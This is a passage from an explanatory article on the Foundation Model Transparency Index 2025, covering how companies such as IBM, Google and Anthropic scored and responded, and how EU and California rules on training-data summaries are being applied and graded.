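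Wan and colleagues accept that the index also rewards effort. In 2025 they gave companies a sample answer for each indicator for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the samples' format. The researchers say the samples made answers more specific and easier to compare. That helps readers, but some of IBM's 31-point rise may come from better guidance on how to earn points.

Companies can also earn points for having nothing to disclose. In 2024, IBM said that people had written keyword lists for its model, and it earned no points on four indicators about those workers' locations, pay, instructions and protections. In 2025, it said it had acquired no new human-made data, and it earned all three points for such data, according to Stanford CRFM. It takes a company much less work to say that it doesn't use a practice than to document one. Some companies asked in 2024 for a "not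 applicable" option, which the yes-or-no scoring did not allow. Leaving indicators that don't apply out of a company's total would fix this, but companies would then have different maximum scores.

Besides Stanford's partnerships with Google and IBM and Klyman's move to Google, the team has ties to EU policy. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice. The 2025 paper compares companies that signed the code with those that did not, and the team aligned its indicators with the EU's template for describing training data. The team expects the AI Act's requirement to publish such a description to raise future scores, so the index will measure the effects of a policy that Bommasani helped write part of.

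Percy Liang, another member of the team, co-founded the AI company Together AI, which the index does not score. Shayne Longpre worked on projects affiliated with BigCode in 2023, and BigCode's StarCoder came first in the 2024 edition. The team disclosed all of these ties. The ties have no simple relationship to the 2025 score changes. Google and IBM are Stanford's two partners, and Google's score fell by 6 points while IBM's rose by 31.

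## How have companies, commentators and lawmakers responded?

IBM advertises its score, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon acknowledge that they withhold information and sometimes explain why. The biggest change since the 2025 edition has come from EU law. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine companies that do not publish a summary of their training data. At least nine of the 13 companies in the index have published one, though most of the summaries are vague.

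### What the companies said

In an article about its Granite models, IBM announced its score of 95 and noted that the next company scored 23 points lower. Heiko Ludwig, who manages Granite's data platforms, said IBM's pitch to customers has always been "Here is how the sausage is made." IBM has commercial reasons to be open. It protects customers on its watsonx platform against copyright claims, and says it avoided copyrighted content when it collected training data. It also records exactly which documents it trained on. IBM can therefore answer questions about its data easily and with less fear of a lawsuit.

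IBM later released descriptions of its Granite 4.0 models and their datasets in a format that software can read. According to IBM's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, this is a first step toward an AI "bill of materials," a standard record of a model's data, code, hardware and governance. Customers could use such records to compare models or check them automatically against their own security rules.

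IBM also argues that ethical practices are profitable. It cites a survey of 915 executives, run with the University of Notre Dame, in which organizations that invested the most in AI ethics reported 30% higher operating profit from AI than those that invested the least. This is weak evidence that the ethics spending caused the higher profit, since more profitable companies can afford to spend more on ethics.

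Google acknowledged on 30 indicators that it does not publish the information. Wan and colleagues list the reasons it gave for some of them.

| Information withheld | Google's reason |
|---|---|
| Training data and its sources | Attackers could plant harmful material in the data |
| Compute and model architecture | Competitors could learn trade secrets, and others could reverse-engineer the model |
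| Environmental impact | The industry has no standard way to report it |
| Total cost of the model | The figure is highly confidential |
| Main distribution channels and effects of use | Some of this is hard to measure |

The environmental reason is the weakest, because a company can publish its method along with its figures, as IBM did. The argument about compute is stronger. Google said that disclosing the number of operations "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if it also had to describe the model's architecture and training data.

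Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 indicators in its transparency report, calling the information proprietary and citing competition and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 33 indicators. For both companies, these statements cover about half as many indicators as the company failed to satisfy. Companies often left such answers blank in earlier editions of the index, so readers can now at least see that the omissions are deliberate.

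Seven companies declined to take part: 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply. Wan and colleagues report three of the reasons for declining but not which companies gave them.

### Why companies disclose such different amounts

Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to companies' own priorities. They agree that copyright lawsuits and competition discourage companies from describing their data and computing power, which helps explain why upstream scores are low on average. But within the same industry, IBM earned every upstream point and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. They add that even without those three companies, scores on each large upstream topic range from 0% to 90%. In their figures, this is true of data acquisition and compute, but not of data properties, where the highest score after IBM's is Writer's 40%.

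The gap between Meta and IBM has widened since 2024, which also supports their view. And some of what Meta withholds has little to do with copyright or trade secrets. Meta earned no points for disclosing the safeguards it builds into its model, while Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 80% of the available points.

The alternative explanation is that some companies have much more to lose from disclosure than others. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a list of training sources could help future plaintiffs. Leading developers also compete on computing power and methods, whereas a competitor would gain little from learning how IBM trained a small model for $10 million. IBM's business customers may also ask for this information, while most ChatGPT users would have little use for a list of data suppliers.

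If this is right, the leading developers should be secretive mainly about how they build their models, and the scores fit that prediction. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum scored well below the other companies on upstream indicators but slightly above them on downstream ones. Anthropic earned only 3 of the 34 upstream points but 43 of the other 66. A company that simply gave transparency a low priority would probably do badly in all three groups of indicators, as xAI did.

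Both explanations are probably partly right. Differences in cost could explain much of the upstream gap between IBM and the leading developers. They explain less convincingly why Meta discloses so much less about safeguards than Anthropic and OpenAI, which face similar pressures. No leading developer has tried to disclose as much as IBM, so the index cannot show how much doing so would cost a leading developer.

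### How commentators used the results

Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, says in its highlights that "AI companies grew less transparent this year." The highlight gives the average scores from the transparency index's three editions but does not mention that the indicators changed or that most of the fall comes from scoring different companies. The report repeats the transparency index's figures, and Stanford HAI helped create that index, so the report does not independently confirm the decline.

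Other commentators have focused on which disclosures would be useful. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should first decide who will read a report and what decisions it should inform. Investors need to know about financial risks, governments about effects on society, and safety researchers about the models themselves. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope.

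Their argument is a challenge to any single transparency score, because a total of 40 does not show whether a company has published what an investor or a safety researcher needs. But they also want companies to report in standard formats so that readers can compare one company with another, and the index's 100 common questions make that easier. Readers can ignore the total and look only at the topics relevant to them.

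In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), written with Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, two of the index's lead researchers, Klyman and Bommasani, argue that current data transparency rules often miss their aims. They attribute this partly to policymakers paying too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective.

In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, written with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina for Our World in Data, Bachler (2026) makes a more specific proposal, that companies start by disclosing training compute. The article points to promises made in September 2026, when OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company wanted to "be extremely transparent" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on." Both companies had earned none of the nine compute points in the 2025 index.

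The case for publishing compute is that it would help people judge how fast AI could advance. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. Adding computing power requires chip factories, data centers and electricity supplies that take years to build. Better methods have no such limits, so if they drive most progress, governments may have less time to react. Outsiders cannot easily separate the two, because estimates of a model's training compute can be off by a factor of 30 or more. According to Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, researchers have no estimate for most of the past year's leading models. She adds that companies could publish the figures immediately, because they already have them for regulators.

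A reader of Ritchie's article objected that companies would count operations in different ways. This seems to be a real problem, because Writer's figures are hard to reconcile with its reported costs. Companies could reduce it by explaining how they calculated the total, as the index already requires.

Google's objection also has some merit. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token it trains on. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B has about 8 billion parameters and trained on 12 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, close to the 5.7 × 10²³ that IBM reported. Anyone who knows the compute and the amount of data can therefore estimate a model's size. But if a company publishes its compute and says only that it used more than 10 trillion tokens, outsiders can calculate just a rough upper limit on the size.

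### What the law requires companies to publish

Lawmakers have had limited success in getting companies to keep voluntary promises. Stanford HAI notes that Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 late, and that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments.

EU law now requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using an official template, according to the European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by August 2025.

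The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But it will not audit the training data itself, according to *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. As with the index, a company could therefore publish an inaccurate summary of that data without anyone noticing.

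California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which legislators passed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. These requirements overlap with an area of the index where companies scored poorly, the reporting of risk evaluations.

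A separate California law, the Training Data Transparency Act, requires a "high-level summary" of training data. The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic described the training data broadly, without details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

These laws do not cover most of the index's weakest topics. Stanford HAI identifies four on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, compute, how people use the models, and the effects on society. The EU summary and California's data law address only training data. The EU's Code of Practice only encourages companies to consider publishing more of the documentation they prepare under the AI Act.

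### What the training-data summaries contain

Several large developers did not follow the rule in its first year, when the EU could not enforce it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral for publishing only short passages about the training data of new models. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published summaries that followed the template, as Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

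Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for the summaries and grades them from A+ to F. It had found 39 by August 7, 2026, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80. Enforcement probably explains much of the increase, though AIAL may also have found some summaries it had missed before.

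The table below compares AIAL's grades for recent models with the points each company earned for data acquisition and data properties in the 2025 index.

| Company | Data points in 2025 (of 17) | Model with a summary | Transparency grade | Usefulness grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 17 | None found | – | – |
| Writer | 9 | None found | – | – |
| Meta | 5 | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Google | 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
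| Anthropic | 3 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 3 | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Amazon | 2 | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 1 | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Midjourney | 0 | Image and video models | D | D+ |
| Mistral | 0 | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | 0 | Grok 4.5 | C | C |

AI21 Labs and Alibaba do not appear on AIAL's lists. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned no points for data in the 2025 index, but all three have now published summaries under the law. So have Adobe, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined to take part in the index.

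AIAL lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. They include several from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, IBM's Granite 4.1 and Writer's Palmyra X5. If AIAL is right, IBM and Writer, the two companies with the highest index scores, have not met a legal duty that xAI has met for at least some of its models. But AIAL calls the list preliminary, and some entries may be wrong. For example, Writer had released Palmyra X5 by May 2025. If the model was already on the EU market then, its summary is not due until August 2027.

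OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that a company can fill in the template while revealing little. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. These are the top ranges on the form, so the real amounts could be far larger. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Where the form asks for the most relevant website domains, OpenAI lists types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. It ticked "Other" when asked whether it has commercial licensing agreements for data, and wrote that its partnerships may include access to non-public content.

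The summary does contain some useful facts. OpenAI names its web crawler and explains how websites can block it. The company says it may train on people's conversations with ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, and names three of its own models that it used to generate synthetic data.

AIAL found similar gaps elsewhere. As of August, no company had named the websites it crawled, and most that used Common Crawl did not say which version, so copyright holders cannot check whether the archive included their work. Many summaries were also hard to find. AIAL gave its highest grades to smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which shows that the template allows much more detail. As in the index, though, the most open developers are not building the most advanced models.

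The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. AIAL says the office is also investigating whether companies have complied with the rule on summaries.

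OpenAI's summary could earn the company several points for data acquisition in the index's next edition, for example by naming its crawler and the sources of its synthetic data. It would probably earn few or no points for data properties, because it gives only a minimum size for the data and no breakdown by language or subject. As of early December 2026, Stanford CRFM still lists the December 2025 edition as the latest.
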